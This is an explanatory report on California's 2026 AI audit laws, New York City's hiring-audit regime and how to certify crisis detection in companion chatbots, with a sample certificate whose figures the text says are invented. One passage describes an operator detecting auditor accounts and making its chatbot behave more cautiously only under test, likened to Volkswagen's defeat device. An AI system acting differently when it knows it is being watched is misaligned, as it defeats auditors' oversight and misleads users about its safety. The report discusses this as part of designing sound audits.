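Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates independent verification organizations, AI auditors that the state designates for their expertise in assessing risks and choosing how to measure them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. It must consider applicants' technical staff, their independence and how they manage conflicts of interest. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

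Using a designated organisation is voluntary. The company being assessed may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The organisation still has an incentive to please a client who might return in two years, as auditors did under the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

SB 813 also affects lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. An auditor's examination of the system under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An operator could cite the audit as evidence of reasonable care, and a plaintiff could answer that the auditor examined only controls or that the operator replaced the model afterwards. The audit's scope and date are therefore worth recording precisely.

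AB 1405 regulates auditors more widely. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law does not, so an auditor could join the company soon after finishing.

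The auditor's report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. It must end with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards.

Operators of existing chatbots must complete their first audit under Adam's Law by 1 January 2029, the day auditor registration becomes compulsory. An operator that finishes early could therefore use an unregistered auditor, to whom AB 1405's independence rules would not apply. Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but the version of the audit section that should apply does not define "independent".

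Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". None of the crisis benchmarks described earlier sets an acceptable miss rate. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and called the two laws a first step. Gluck, the policy analyst who compared the state chatbot laws, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If more states require audits before anyone agrees on a crisis-detection standard, auditors will mostly check documents.

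### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has more experience with compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

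Unlike Adam's Law, this law requires auditors to measure outcomes. For each sex and racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

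For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 percent). The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so these figures are not compliance rates. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

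In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

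Complaints are an equally poor way to find missed crises, because a user who never saw a referral may not know the chatbot should have made one. Adam's Law could also produce null compliance. If an operator publishes no audit summary, the public may not know whether it earns less than $500 million, excludes children, or has ignored the law. A public list of the operators that must be audited would remove this doubt.

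### What an auditor needs to see

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of the New York regime. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and tool vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. An auditor of a companion chatbot could have the same trouble getting data from several companies, since the operator may rent its language model from one company and its crisis classifier from another.

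Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access to find hidden failures and explain them. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, and outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

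For crisis detection, black-box access is enough to estimate the rates of missed crises and false alarms on test conversations. The auditor needs outside-the-box access to learn which version users receive and to sample conversations that the system did not flag. White-box access is less important for a certificate, though it could help explain why a system misses certain expressions of crisis.

Adam's Law entitles the auditor to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, but does not expressly provide access to the running system, a test account or conversation logs. The operator may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on its premises. These precautions are sensible for private conversations, but they could prevent the auditor from keeping the records another expert would need to check the result.

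Researchers not hired by an operator are in a weaker position. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that companies' terms of service can discourage independent safety testing, because researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. It proposes that companies promise not to punish good-faith research. Without such a promise, an operator could suspend the account of a researcher who poses as a suicidal user.

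### What a certificate should state

A certificate marked only "compliant" would leave out most of what a reader needs. The table shows what a useful one could contain, using invented results with exact 95 percent intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | App version 8.2, with its language model, prompt, classifier, threshold and memory settings |
| Population | US users aged 13 and over who write in English |
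| Crisis definition | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, open or indirect |
| Detection | User sees a referral within two replies |
| Reference standard | Majority of three clinicians who did not see the app's replies; kappa 0.72 |
| Sensitivity | 285 of 300 crisis conversations: 95.0% (91.9–97.2%) |
| – open expressions | 198 of 200: 99.0% (96.4–99.9%) |
| – indirect expressions | 87 of 100: 87.0% (78.8–92.9%) |
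| Specificity | 2,994 of 3,000 harmless conversations: 99.8% (99.6–99.9%) |
| Exclusions | 9 conversations that the clinicians found too ambiguous to label |
| Not tested | Spanish, voice, conversations of more than 50 messages |
| Auditor | Name, registration number, fee and who paid it |
| Dates | Tested 6–10 March 2028; expires 10 September 2028 or at the next material change, if earlier |

These results support a claim of sensitivity above 90 percent overall, but not for indirect expressions. A reader can also use the subgroup rows to estimate sensitivity for another app's users. Two thirds of the crisis conversations in this test are open. If only half of an app's users in crisis express it openly, the expected sensitivity is 93 percent (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.87).

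The interval for specificity is narrow, but small differences within it greatly change the share of flags that are correct. At a base rate of 0.15 percent, a specificity of 99.8 percent means that about 42 percent of flags are correct. Across the interval, that share ranges from about 25 to 66 percent. An operator that planned to alert parents would need a larger test of harmless conversations before relying on this figure.

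The expiry date limits how long an operator can advertise an old result, and setting it at six months is a judgement call. It mainly guards against changes in how users write, while the clause on material changes covers model updates. An operator could extend the certificate after a small change by submitting a paired comparison with the certified version.

The certificate should also list any earlier audits of the same version, including those the operator ended early. Under Adam's Law, the duty to send a summary begins when the operator receives the audit, so an operator that expects a bad result could dismiss the auditor before receiving it. Listing every attempt would make it harder for an operator to try different auditors until one gives a favourable result.

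### Secret tests and public scrutiny

Developers can train on the test conversations if an auditor publishes them, but if the auditor keeps them secret, the public has to trust that the cases are realistic and the labels correct.

Test cases are also hard to keep secret, because every message an auditor types into the app reaches the operator's servers. An operator that can identify the auditor's accounts could copy the cases or make the chatbot more cautious for those accounts. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. US regulators exposed this in 2015.

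Auditors can reduce the risk by using accounts that look ordinary and spreading the conversations over several weeks. They should also treat each test case as used after an operator's app has received it. They could instead test an isolated copy of the app that keeps no logs. This protects the cases, but auditors then have to confirm that the copy matches the version users have.

Without exposing the cases, the auditor can publish the labelling instructions, the number of cases in each subgroup, the method of choosing them and the rules for exclusions. A second group of clinicians, whom neither the auditor nor the operator chose, could relabel a random sample in confidence and publish how often they agreed with the original labels.

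The auditor can also prove later that it did not change the cases after seeing the results. Before the test, it runs the file of cases and labels through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing even one label would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct a file of this kind from the code. When the auditor retires the cases and releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and compare it with the published one. A match shows only that the file is unchanged, so outsiders still have to read the released conversations to judge whether the test was fair.
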